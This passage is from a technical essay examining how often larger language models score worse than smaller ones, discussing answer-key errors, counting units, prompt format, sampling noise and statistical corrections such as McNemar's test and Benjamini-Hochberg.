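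Ten of its tasks overlap with the 46. Lourie and colleagues took 200 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at various points in training. These covered five sizes from 20 million to 1 billion parameters, five collections of text and eight points in training. They measured the loss of both groups of models on C4, so that the horizontal axes matched. Three tasks showed different trends:

| Task | Gadre and colleagues' models | DataDecide models |
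|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Nonmonotonic | Clean upward trend |
| BoolQ | Visible trend | Trendless |
| MMLU | Upward | Upward, but with a different shape and amount of noise |

CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, is the important case for a reversal rate because it would count as a possible reversal in the first group of models and as smooth in the second.

As the first section described, a narrow range of loss hid the trend on BoolQ. The missing part of the curve is probably at the low-loss end, which Gadre and colleagues' larger models reach. Magnusson and colleagues report that their models achieved non-trivial scores on all ten tasks except BoolQ. Adding DataDecide's smallest models would widen the range of loss but probably only add more scores near chance.

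The two groups of models have different architectures, and the two sets of tests differ in several details. DataDecide follows *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard meant to make scores comparable between papers. CommonsenseQA has five answer options in OLMES and four in LLM Foundry, so guessing scores 20% in OLMES and 25% in LLM Foundry. OLMES places five hand-picked solved examples before each question, while LLM Foundry varies the number by task and uses ten for CommonsenseQA. The prompts are also worded differently.

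The format of the question can also differ. In the multiple-choice format, the model sees all the options with letters beside them and predicts the right letter. In the cloze format, it sees only the question, and the evaluator compares the probabilities the model gives to the text of each answer. Small models generally need the cloze format because they can't yet answer by letter. The choice of format can change a larger model's score a great deal. Gu and colleagues list published scores for Meta's Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, of 60.2% in the cloze format and 78.6% in the multiple-choice format, both with 25 solved examples. DataDecide uses cloze accuracy throughout.

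Lourie and colleagues didn't vary these details one at a time, so we don't know which of them removed the falls from CommonsenseQA. The narrower range of the DataDecide models may also have contributed, if the falls in the other group lie outside that range.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

Lourie and colleagues excluded one of the ten shared tasks from their analysis: SIQA, which asks about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations. LLM Foundry's version had incorrect gold labels, so it marked wrong answers as correct. Its developers fixed the error in version 0.5.0, but Gadre and colleagues had used version 0.4.0 for at least some of their experiments.

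An error like this can produce a reversal by itself. Suppose that a test has two options per question, as LLM Foundry's SIQA does, and that the answer key is wrong on a fraction q of the questions. If the errors are spread evenly, a model whose true accuracy is p scores

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = q + p(1 − 2q)

When q is one half, every model scores 50%, so the task looks flat. Better models score lower when q is larger. For example, at q = 0.6, raising a model's true accuracy from 60% to 80% lowers its score from 48% to 44%.

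SIQA is one of the original 46 tasks, so it is counted in the denominator of the 39%. Removing it would leave 17 or 18 predictable tasks out of 45, which is 38% or 40%. This would change the headline figure only slightly, but it would change a count of inverse tasks much more if SIQA was one of only a few.

### A predictable average of irregular tasks

Gadre and colleagues concluded from the same data that scaling is reliable. Their claim is about average error over a selection of tasks, while Lourie and colleagues looked at each task separately, so the two papers are compatible.

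Gadre and colleagues selected 17 of the 46 tasks, on each of which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 percentage points above chance. This excluded tasks on which their small models scored near chance, such as MMLU. For each collection of text, they fitted their formula to six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, then used it to predict the error rate of the model with 6.9 billion parameters. Training the six models took about a twentieth of the compute used to train the larger one.

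The table shows how far each prediction missed, as a percentage of the true error rate. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA are science tests.

| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 28.96% | 15.01% | 16.80% | 79.58% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5.21% | 14.39% | 8.44% | 25.73% |
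| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26.06% | 16.55% | 1.92% | 81.96% |

The predicted averages are impressively close, though the 0.05% miss is probably partly luck. When Gadre and colleagues left the model with 1.4 billion parameters out of the fit, that miss grew to 10.64%. The predictions for single tasks are much worse, but a large miss doesn't mean performance fell. For example, the error rate on HellaSwag could drop steadily and still end up far from the fitted curve.

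Averages are easier to predict than individual task scores because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the predictions for 17 tasks were typically off by 8 percentage points, and the errors were independent, the prediction for the average would typically be off by 8/√17, or about 2 points. Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, so the gain is smaller. Improvements on other tasks can similarly offset reversals. If 14 tasks gain 4 points each and the other 3 lose 5 points each, the average still rises by 2.4 points.

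Task selection explains less of this success than one might expect. The 17 tasks include CommonsenseQA, despite its nonmonotonic curve. Gadre and colleagues also predicted the average over all 46 tasks, including the 28 that Lourie and colleagues later called irregular, and were still within 3%.

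## Counts by subtask and by single question

How often larger models do worse depends on the unit counted. An average can rise while some of its tasks get worse, a task's score can rise while some of its subtasks get worse, and a subtask's score can rise while models start to miss some of its questions. The same set of answers in *On the Limits of Scale* gives a rate of 1.4%, 3.6%, 19% or 52%, depending on the unit. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, counted single questions and found that 7.7% favoured small models, though much of that advantage disappeared when the prompt asked for a short answer.

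### Flips between two models

*On the Limits of Scale* covers 19 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They come from four families: Qwen3-VL (six sizes), InternVL3.5 (eight), Gemma 3 (three) and Molmo 2 (two). Each model answered the same 29,386 questions from eight benchmarks. The subtasks are the benchmarks' own categories, such as organic chemistry.

The study compares every pair of models within a family, question by question. A flip is a question that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. For each pair and subtask,

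net = (smaller right, larger wrong) − (larger right, smaller wrong)

The difference in accuracy between two models depends only on the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. For example, the Jigsaw subtask has 150 questions that ask which image is the missing piece of a picture. Qwen's 4-billion-parameter model got 45 of them right that its 30-billion-parameter model got wrong, and the larger model got 9 right that the smaller one got wrong. The smaller model therefore answered 36 more of the 150 questions correctly, a difference of 24 percentage points.

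A comparison counts as a case of inverse scaling if the net is at least 5 and the subtask has at least 20 questions. Requiring a net of 5 is much stricter for small subtasks than for large ones. It is a gap of 25 percentage points on a subtask with 20 questions, but less than half a percentage point on one with 1,162.

By this rule, the larger model did worse in 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%). It was ahead in 74.8% of all comparisons, and it led by a net of at least 5 in 5,000 (47.9%), about 13 times as often as the smaller model did. In almost half of the comparisons, neither model led by 5 or more. If a lead of any size counted, the larger model would have done worse in at most 25.2% of comparisons, and in fewer if some of those were ties.

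### From 1.4% to 52%

The totals also show how many subtasks had enough questions to count. The four families have 15, 28, 3 and 1 pairs of models, or 47 altogether, and 10,434 divided by 47 is 222. The number of comparisons for each family is likewise 222 times its number of pairs. With 222 subtasks, we can work out the rate for several other units:

| Unit | With a case | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
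| Smallest against largest model, on each subtask | 9 | 666 | 1.4% |
| Every pair of models, on each subtask | 375 | 10,434 | 3.6% |
| Neighbouring sizes only, on each subtask | 197 | 3,330 | 5.9% |
| One family on one subtask, any pair | 171 | 888 | 19% |
| One subtask, any pair in any family | 115 | 222 | 52% |

The last two rates are higher because each unit has more chances to produce a case. InternVL has 28 pairs of models, and a case in any pair makes the whole scaling curve count. A subtask has 47 pairs across the four families. If the 375 cases were spread at random, they would reach about 82% of subtasks, but they reach only 52%, so they are clustered. Thirteen subtasks with cases in at least three families contain 129 of the 375. Five of these subtasks belong to BLINK, a visual perception benchmark where the rate per comparison is 14.4%.

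Cases are also more common between neighbouring sizes than between the ends of a family. Of the nine cases in the first row, four are from Qwen (2 billion parameters against 235 billion), five are from Gemma (4 billion against 27 billion) and none are from InternVL (1 billion against 241 billion). That row leaves out Molmo because it has only two sizes, 4 and 8 billion. Including Molmo's 20 cases would raise the rate to 29 of 888, or 3.3%. Most of the difference between 1.4% and 3.3% thus comes from one pair of models whose sizes differ only by a factor of two.

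Someone choosing between two particular models needs a rate per pair, and would do best to look up the results on the subtask they care about. The 19% is the closest to a share of scaling curves, since one family's results on one subtask make one curve. The 52% is the share of subtasks on which a smaller model beats a larger one in at least one of four families, which is a much weaker criterion.

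*On the Limits of Scale* also reports that 87% of curves are "non-monotonic". This is 87% of the 171 curves that already contained a case, so it can't be compared with the 888. It describes the shape of the reversals, not how common they are. Twenty of the 171 are Molmo curves, which have only two points and so can't change direction. Of the other 151, 148 or 149 change direction at least once. Only two or three fall all the way, so inverse scaling across the whole range was rare even among curves chosen because a smaller model had won somewhere. One curve that falls throughout is Gemma 3's on basic economic principles, where accuracy fell by 15.5 points from the smallest model to the middle one and by another 23.9 to the largest.

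Reversals are much rarer on whole benchmarks than on subtasks. The paper's tables give overall accuracy on nine sets of questions (one benchmark appears twice), which allows 423 comparisons between models of the same family. The smaller model scored higher in 12 of these, or 2.8%, counting every difference, however small. On subtasks, the same criterion gives a rate of up to 25.2%.

### How many of the cases hold up

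The choice of 5 as the minimum net matters a great deal, and much more for the subtask rate than its round number suggests:

| Minimum net | Cases | Share of comparisons | Subtasks with a case | Share of subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 375 | 3.6% | 115 | 52% |
| 10 | 132 | 1.3% | 44 | 20% |
| 15 | 56 | 0.5% | 25 | 11% |
| 20 | 21 | 0.2% | 9 | 4% |

The researchers also tested each case for statistical significance with an exact version of McNemar's test, which calculates how often a split at least as lopsided would occur if each flip were equally likely to favour either model. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, 133 of the 375 cases (35.5%) are significant. Only 19 of the 183 cases with a net of 5 to 7 are significant.

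These p-values are not adjusted for the number of comparisons, and chance alone produces some large flips among 10,434 of them. The appendix therefore applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, set to keep the expected share of false positives among the significant results below 5%. Correcting over the 375 cases leaves 54 significant, and correcting over all 10,434 comparisons leaves 16, or 0.15%. The second correction is better because the researchers picked the 375 out of the 10,434 for their large nets. The same test in the other direction finds 2,478 comparisons in which the larger model did significantly better.

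The 16 should be read as a minimum, because many subtasks have too few questions for even a real reversal of moderate size to pass the test. Still, anyone who quotes 375 cases, or 52% of subtasks, as established reversals claims far more than the test supports.

It is also not always clear which model is larger, because some are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. Qwen's 30-billion-parameter model uses about 3 billion per token, fewer than the family's ordinary ("dense") 8-billion-parameter model. Leaving out all mixture-of-experts models reduces the count to 193 cases and the number of pairs from 47 to 25, so the rate is 193 of 5,550, or 3.5%, almost the same as before. Instead requiring the larger model to use at least twice as many parameters per token gives 239 of 8,214, or 2.9%.

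The models within these families also differ in more than size. In 104 of the 375 cases, the two models have different kinds of vision encoder, the part that processes the image. Their training data may differ too.

Faulty answer keys explain some of the flips, but probably not most. The researchers had GPT-5.4 check 1,300 flips in which the smaller model was right, and it classified 97.4% as genuine errors by the larger model. Three of the researchers then labelled 127 of these flips. By majority vote, 84.3% were genuine errors and 15.7% had a bad key or an ambiguous question. The 15.7% figure may be somewhat too high for the flips as a whole, because the sample included extra questions that a model had already flagged. A genuine error on one question doesn't establish a reversal on the subtask, since larger models make some errors even where they are better overall.

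The actual scores also change how we interpret some of the strongest cases, because the larger model did much worse than guessing. In BLINK's Forensic Detection subtask, the model has to identify which of four images is a real photograph. When the researchers reran it, InternVL's 2-billion-parameter model scored 23.5%, about the same as guessing, and its 30-billion-parameter model scored 2.3%. In Multi-view Reasoning, where the model has to decide whether a camera moved left or right, Qwen's 2- and 8-billion-parameter models both scored 51.9% and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 24.1%. A model that gets two-option questions wrong three times out of four is responding to something related to the correct answer. It may, for example, be confusing camera movement with the movement of objects in the picture.

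In these cases, the larger model gives fewer right answers, so a user would be worse off with it, but the smaller model has no skill that the larger one lacks. Jigsaw is a better example of a lost skill. In the rerun, Qwen's 4-billion-parameter model scored 80.7% and its 30-billion-parameter model scored 64.0%, both well above the 50% expected from guessing.

### Counting single questions

Larger models miss single questions that smaller ones got right far more often than they score lower on a whole subtask. In Multi-view Reasoning, InternVL's 1-billion-parameter model was right and its 2-billion-parameter model wrong on 62 of 133 questions. The reverse happened on 54, so the larger model got only 8 fewer questions right. Counting by single question would give a reversal rate of 47% here, although the two models' accuracies differ by just 6 percentage points.

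Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, made an early and careful attempt to count the single questions on which larger models do worse. They used BERT, an older language model that needs further training for each task. They trained 50 models at each of five sizes, with different random seeds, and calculated how often models of each size answered each question correctly. To allow for chance, they subtracted the share of questions on which accuracy fell between two mixed groups, each half small models and half large.

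By this method, the largest models did worse than the smallest on at least 1–4% of questions, depending on the task, although overall accuracy rose by 2–10 points.

Wrong labels accounted for only some of these reversals. One of the researchers checked questions that the small models almost always got right and the large ones almost always got wrong, along with questions from the rest of the test, without knowing which group each came from. In MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, 66% of the labels in the first group were correct, compared with 86% in the rest.

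Hakim's 7.7% is higher, and it rests on a weaker comparison. He ran 31 models, with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 questions from five benchmarks. For each question, he compared the average accuracy of small models (at most 10 billion parameters) with that of large ones (at least 70 billion). Small models did better on 115 questions:

| Benchmark | Favour small models | Questions | Rate |
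|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 34 | 300 | 11.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 | 300 | 9.7% |
| ARC-Easy | 28 | 300 | 9.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13 | 300 | 4.3% |
| MMLU-STEM | 11 | 285 | 3.9% |

Large models did better on 715 questions (48.1%). Another 402 hardly distinguished between models, because nearly all models got them right or nearly all got them wrong. Small models did better on 13.9% of the 830 questions with a clear winner.

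Hakim selected the 115 questions for having a gap in favour of small models, so he can't treat the fact that they all have one as a sign of systematic decline. The paper gives the cut-off as zero in one place and 5 points in another, but either rule excludes every question on which large models did better. The average gap of 28.4 points and the tests comparing small and large models on the selected questions have the same problem. If men and women were equally good at an exam, picking only the questions on which women happened to outscore men would produce equally impressive statistics.

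The paper refers to 10 small and 11 large models, but its list contains 19 with at most 10 billion parameters and only four with at least 70 billion. If these four made up the large group, a single wrong answer would lower its accuracy on a question by 25 percentage points. All four are Llama models, and one is a base model, not trained to follow instructions. The small group includes many other families, so the 7.7%, like a count over HELM's pooled models, also reflects differences in training and isn't a rate of reversals within families.

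A much larger comparison finds fewer reversed questions and attributes most of them to the questions themselves. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, analysed the answers of 114 models to 19,164 questions. They modelled the probability that a model agrees with the answer key as

P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's general ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is the curve's steepness, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The probability is close to c for very weak models and to d for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fitted the curve to each question twice, once with d = 1, so that the strongest models always agree with the key, and once with d = 0, so that they never do.

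The second version fitted better for 874 questions, or 4.6%. Of these, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, which leaves about 170 questions (0.9%) on which stronger models seem to do worse for some other reason. The comparison is by ability, not size, and spans many model families. The 81% comes from GPT-5.4's summary of strong models' reasoning. This could favour those models' answers over the key, so 0.9% may be too low.

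Most of the 874 come from benchmarks that ask which of several responses is better, and such questions are easily mislabeled. On a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, Land and Bikel found only 5 reversed questions in 1,296, or 0.4%. Hakim's rate on the original GSM8K is 4.3%, about eleven times as high. One possible reason is that his models wrote out their solutions, and a program then had to find the answer in the text.

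Flawed questions are another possible reason. According to Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, about 5% of GSM8K questions are invalid, for example because of ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key, which is close to Hakim's 4.3%. They used answer patterns to flag questions where models that answered correctly tended to score low on the rest of the benchmark or fail other questions, and experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the flagged questions. Hakim tested whether models had memorised his questions, but reports no check of the answer keys for the 115.

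### Reversals that disappear with a different prompt

A wrong answer key stays wrong whatever the prompt, so it can't explain reversals that disappear when the prompt changes. In an early demonstration of such reversals, Wei, Kim and colleagues tested PaLM on eleven tasks that had shown inverse scaling in earlier tests, and four still did. Adding one solved example to the prompt made three of the four curves U-shaped and the fourth flat. The largest model scored higher on all four tasks with the example, but scores on the three U-shaped tasks still fell with model size before rising, so the example removed the reversal from only one task.

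Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, had a stronger effect. With it, scores rose steadily with model size on four of the six tasks the paper reports on. One of the four is a set of questions containing negations, on which even the best model had scored close to chance with the original prompt. On the fifth task, models of every size scored almost 100%. Scores on the sixth became an inverted U, with a slight drop at the largest size. On one of the four improving tasks, however, scores rose with size partly because the prompt made the smaller models worse.

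*On the Limits of Scale* reports a similar mixture. Its main results come from prompts that ask for the answer alone. When the researchers reran both models in all 375 cases with chain-of-thought prompts, the smaller model kept a net lead of at least 5 in only 96 cases (25.6%). The larger model led by at least 5 in 101 cases, and neither did in the other 178. The larger models recovered 43.5% of the questions they had lost. Their accuracy rose by an average of 5.2 points and the smaller models' fell by 3.9, so a good part of the change came from the smaller models getting worse.

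Only 8 of 105 cases remained on MMMU's university-level test questions, compared with 40 of 95 on BLINK. This fits the idea that writing out steps helps more when the difficulty is in the reasoning than when the model has misread the image, but that wasn't tested directly.

The 96 surviving cases don't give a reversal rate for chain-of-thought prompting, because the researchers didn't rerun the other 10,059 comparisons, and some of those may have become cases under the new prompt. The drop from 375 to 96 also exaggerates the effect of reasoning. When comparisons are picked for a large net, part of that net is usually due to luck and would tend to disappear under any other prompt.

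Hakim reran seven models on his 115 questions with the original prompt and two prompts that asked for shorter answers. The "brief" prompt allowed up to 50 words for mathematics, and a letter plus one sentence for multiple-choice questions. The "direct" prompt asked for the answer only. Under the original prompt, the small models scored 84.4% and the large ones 40.2%, a gap of 44.2 points. The brief prompt raised the large models' score to 66.5% and lowered the small models' score by 3.1 points, which cut the gap by 67%, to 14.8 points. The direct prompt cut the gap to 7.8 points, but both groups scored lower than they did with the brief prompt.

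The effect of the brief prompt was very uneven. Positive gaps in this table favour small models:

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, original prompt | Gap, brief prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| MMLU-STEM | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| BoolQ | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 |

On GSM8K and MMLU-STEM, the large models came out ahead instead, so wrong answer keys probably don't explain most of the reversals there. But these two benchmarks contribute only 24 questions between them, and small models stayed ahead on the other three.

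Hakim's explanation is that large models "overthink", writing too much and abandoning the right answer. The brief prompt shortened their typical response from 197 tokens to 78, but it also changed the answer format, which the scoring depends on. The original multiple-choice prompt gives the question followed by "Answer:" without asking for a letter, while the brief prompt explicitly asks for one. Models could write at most 512 tokens, and a response counted as wrong if the program couldn't extract an answer from it.

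The results fit this second explanation at least as well. A gap of 71.4 points on ARC-Easy means the large models scored at most 28.6% on those questions, which is about the level of guessing on a four-option test of easy school science. It seems more plausible that the program couldn't find a letter in many of their responses than that models of this size reasoned their way to wrong answers so often. BoolQ is the only benchmark whose original prompt specified the form of the answer ("Yes" or "No"), and the only one on which the brief prompt didn't help. Hakim suggests instead that BoolQ needs longer answers because the model has to combine information from different parts of a passage.

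A manual check of 200 random responses found that the program extracted 98.5% of answers correctly. The error rate may be higher on the 115 questions because they aren't a random sample. If extraction failed mainly for a few large models on a question, that question would be selected. Checking the large models' wrong answers on these 115 questions would largely settle whether this happened.

Hakim calls the 67% an upper bound because he chose large models with a stronger tendency to overthink. Two of the four, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, fall below his own threshold for a large model, and he lists the 67-billion-parameter one as a base model. His significance test for the improvement uses the 96 of 115 questions that had "sufficient data", and he doesn't explain what was missing from the other 19.

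The most important gap is that he tried the new prompts only on the 115 questions that favoured small models. Short answers might hurt large models on the 715 questions where they did better, particularly in mathematics, where working through the steps often helps. Without results for those 715 questions, we can't tell whether a brief prompt lowers the 7.7% or only changes which questions make it up.

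## How noise and few model sizes distort the count

A scaling curve usually comes from one training run at each size and one set of questions. Another run, or another set of equally good questions, would give a slightly different curve, perhaps with a dip where the first had none. On benchmarks of 200 questions, most curves that truly rise by 2 points per step will show at least one dip by chance. Significance tests screen out most of these false dips, but on short benchmarks they also discard many real reversals.

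### Sampling error

Suppose a model would answer a share p of all possible questions of some kind correctly. Its score on a test of n such questions varies around p with a standard error of

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a 60% accuracy score on 200 questions is 3.5 percentage points. If two models take separate tests of this length, both scores contain errors, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 4.9 points.

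A larger model that is truly better by 2 points will still score lower if chance shifts the difference against it by more than 2 points (0.41 standard errors), which happens 34% of the time. A family of five sizes has four such steps. If the steps were independent, all four would rise with probability 0.66⁴ = 19%, so 81% of curves would have at least one dip. The true figure is higher because neighbouring steps share a model, so a lucky score for that model makes the rise before it larger and a fall after it more likely.

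With 2,000 questions, the standard error of the difference drops to 1.5 points. A dip then appears between two neighbouring model sizes 10% of the time, and at least one dip appears across five sizes 34% to 39% of the time.

Some popular tests are much shorter than either of these. The 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on this and two other mathematics tests, changing only the random seed used to generate answers. It reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The 15-point figure may be a range rather than a standard deviation, because a score on 30 independent right-or-wrong questions can't have a standard deviation above √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. Even a standard deviation of 5 points is enough to hide a true gain of 2.

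The formula assumes that each answer is independent evidence. Asking each of 200 questions ten times provides less evidence than asking 2,000 different questions, because the ten answers to a hard question will mostly be wrong together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives "clustered" standard errors for related answers. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones.

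### Why it helps to test every size on the same questions

If two models take the same test, an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, and much of the error cancels in the difference. Let d be the share of questions on which exactly one of the two models is right, and g the difference in accuracy. Then

SE of the difference = √((d − g²)/n)

If two models had 60% and 62% accuracy and unrelated errors, exactly one of them would be right on 48% of questions, which gives the same 4.9-point standard error as separate tests. Real models' errors overlap more. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of the difference between two models is about the same as that of a single model's score. At 60% accuracy, this corresponds to disagreement on 24% of questions.

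The table gives the chance that a true gain of 2 points shows up as a dip:

| Questions on which exactly one model is right | 200 questions | 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 48% (unrelated errors) | 34% | 10% |
| 24% (Wang's rule of thumb) | 28% | 3% |
| 10% (very similar models) | 19% | 0.2% |

Scaling studies normally give every model size the same test, so the middle row is the best guide. By that row, at least 73% of five-size curves would have a dip with 200 questions, and about 13% would with 2,000. Pairing helps much more with 2,000 questions, because with 200 the remaining error is larger than the accuracy gain from one size to the next.

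Wang also separates the noise due to the choice of questions from the noise due to the model, which may answer the same question differently each time. At the usual settings for generating answers, the noise due to the model is typically larger, and averaging several answers to each question reduces it. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, the scores of two models that solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points to be significant if the analysis treats the tests as separate. Either pairing or averaging lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. A real 5-point fall could therefore be significant only if the analysis does both.

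### McNemar's test

McNemar's test compares two models using only the questions that exactly one of them gets right. If the models are equally good, each of these questions is equally likely to favour either model, so the number out of m that favour the smaller model follows a binomial distribution with m trials and probability ½. The one-sided p-value is the probability, under that distribution, of a number at least as large as the one observed.

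*On the Limits of Scale* counted a case of inverse scaling when the smaller model's net lead was at least 5 questions. Between two equally good models, chance produces such a lead more often as disagreements increase:

| Disagreements | Smallest split that counts | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 to 2 | 5% |
| 20 | 13 to 7 | 13% |
| 50 | 28 to 22 | 24% |
| 100 | 53 to 47 | 31% |

The same net lead can therefore be strong or weak evidence. A lead of 6 has a p-value of 3.5% if the split is 7 to 1, but 16% if it is 16 to 10. In *On the Limits of Scale*, cases with a net lead of 5 to 7 were significant only when they involved few disagreements. The significant cases had a median of 9 disagreements, and the others had a median of 26.

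A non-significant result is poor evidence that the larger model is no worse. Suppose its true score is 5 points lower on a benchmark of 200 questions, where Wang's rule gives a standard error of 3.5 points. A one-sided significance test at the 5% level would detect this drop only 42% of the time. With 2,000 questions, the test would detect it almost every time.

### Too few sizes, or sizes too far apart

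When a family has only three sizes, chance often produces a recognisable shape. If accuracy has no true relation to size and ties are rare, the three scores are equally likely to come in any of six orders. One order is a steady rise and one is a steady fall, so each appears in 1/6 of curves. The middle score is lowest in two orders, which makes a U, and highest in the other two, which makes an inverted U, so each of these appears in 1/3 of curves.

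If noise alone determines the order of scores from three model sizes, the scores will fall with each increase in size one time in six. Classifying the 45 flat tasks in BIG-bench by the order of three scores would therefore produce about 7.5 false "inverse" curves on average, more than the five inverse tasks in the entire suite.

More sizes make a steady fall less likely by chance, but make a dip somewhere on the curve more likely:

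| Sizes | Falls at every step | Has at least one dip | False "inverse" curves among 45 flat tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.7% | 83.3% | 7.5 |
| 4 | 4.2% | 95.8% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.8% | 99.2% | 0.4 |

Adding model sizes makes a study more reliable if it counts only curves that fall at every step, but less reliable if it counts any dip without testing whether the dip is significant.

The opposite error is to miss a real dip between two widely spaced sizes. PaLM's sizes, for example, increase about eightfold at each step. Suppose accuracy on some task would be 50% at 8 billion parameters, 42% at 20 billion and 58% at 62 billion. PaLM's results would show only an 8-point rise. Adding more test questions wouldn't reveal the dip, because PaLM has no model near 20 billion parameters.

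### Many tests at once

At the usual threshold of 5%, one test in 20 gives a false positive when performance has not fallen. A researcher who runs one test on each of 210 tasks should therefore expect about 10 false positives even if larger models do no worse on any task. Testing all ten pairs of model sizes in a family of five raises the number to about 105, though many of these will be on the same tasks.

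The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among significant results, works as follows:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with q/m, the second smallest with 2q/m, the third with 3q/m and so on, where q is the share of false alarms that the researcher will accept.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is no larger than its limit, and call it and every smaller one significant.

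For example, suppose the five smallest of 210 p-values are 0.0003, 0.0004, 0.0006, 0.0020 and 0.0030, and the rest are above 0.05. With q = 5%, the first five limits are 0.00024, 0.00048, 0.00071, 0.00095 and 0.00119. The third p-value is the last one within its limit, so the first three tasks are significant. The smallest p-value counts even though it is above its own limit. Without the correction, all five tasks would have counted.

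The correction's guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of dependent tests. Comparisons within a model family overlap because one weak model affects every pair that includes it. The corrected count is therefore not a count of separate discoveries.

One curve from *On the Limits of Scale* shows several of these problems together. On "Mechanics of Materials", a university subject, the eight InternVL models scored as follows:

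| Parameters (billions) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 30 | 38 | 241 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 27.6 | 48.3 | 44.8 | 31.0 | 51.7 | 58.6 | 62.1 | 27.6 |

Someone with only the 1-, 8- and 38-billion-parameter models would see a steady rise. The full curve falls twice, the second time by 34.5 points. But the test has only 29 questions, so the fall from 48.3% to 44.8% is a single question and the larger fall is ten. The two largest models differed on ten questions, and the smaller one was right on all of them. If the models were equally good, the probability of that would be 1 in 1,024. That would be convincing evidence from a single planned test, but not after a search through 10,434 comparisons, where the correction required a p-value below about 1 in 13,000.

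The same suite has a second set of 364 questions on this subject. On that set, no smaller InternVL model led a larger one by 5 or more questions. The largest model was therefore at most about 1 point behind the second largest, so the collapse was probably due mostly to the particular 29 questions in the first set. This is only one curve, but the paper uses it to illustrate multiple peaks and valleys.

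### Correcting a rate for mistakes

Even without knowing which cases are false, a researcher can correct the overall rate. Sensitivity (se) is the share of real reversals that a counting rule catches. Specificity (sp) is the share of non-reversals that it correctly leaves out. If the true reversal rate is π, the measured rate r includes the real reversals that the rule catches and the false ones that it lets in:

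r = π · se + (1 − π)(1 − sp)

Solving for the true rate gives

π = (r + sp − 1)/(se + sp − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It is very sensitive to specificity when the measured rate is low. For a measured rate of 3.6%, the rate per comparison in *On the Limits of Scale*, and an assumed sensitivity of 60%, the results are:

| Specificity | True rate |
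|---|---|
| 100% | 6.0% |
| 99% | 4.4% |
| 98% | 2.8% |
| 97% | 1.1% |
| 96.4% | 0% |

The true rate could be well above the measured one, or zero, depending on a few percentage points of specificity. Likewise, if Wei and colleagues wrongly gave the inverse label to 2.4% of the BIG-bench tasks that aren't inverse, those mistakes would account for all five tasks labeled inverse.

No single value of specificity or sensitivity applies to every comparison. For the rule that counts a net lead of 5, with 20 disagreements, they depend on how much better one model is:

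| Chance that a disagreement favours the smaller model | Chance that the comparison counts as inverse |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 2% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 60% | 42% |
| 70% | 77% |

In the first two rows, the larger model is truly better, so every counted case is a false alarm. In the last two, the smaller model is better, so the rule should count the comparison. The assumed values of 98% and 60% are therefore plausible, but they aren't measurements. If all the models in a family were equally good and typically had 20 disagreements, chance alone would produce the 13% in the middle row, several times the 3.6% that the study measured.

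Training the same model several times and applying the counting rule to the copies would give a better estimate of specificity, because the copies are all the same size and any "reversal" between them must be false.

### Luck in training

A longer test doesn't remove the random variation between training runs, and a curve with one run per model size doesn't show how large that variation is.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model ten times, changing only the random seed for its starting parameters. They measured how much scores on each benchmark varied between runs and compared that with a 95% confidence interval for sampling error. The table gives the interval as a standard error so that the two columns are in the same unit. The last column is the chance that variation between runs turns a 2-point gain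 into a dip, assuming that scores at both model sizes vary as much as they did in these runs.

| Benchmark | Questions | Sampling error (points) | Variation between runs (points) | Chance of a dip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Below 0.1% |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7% |
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 4% |
| HumanEval | 164 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 10% |
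| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 26% |

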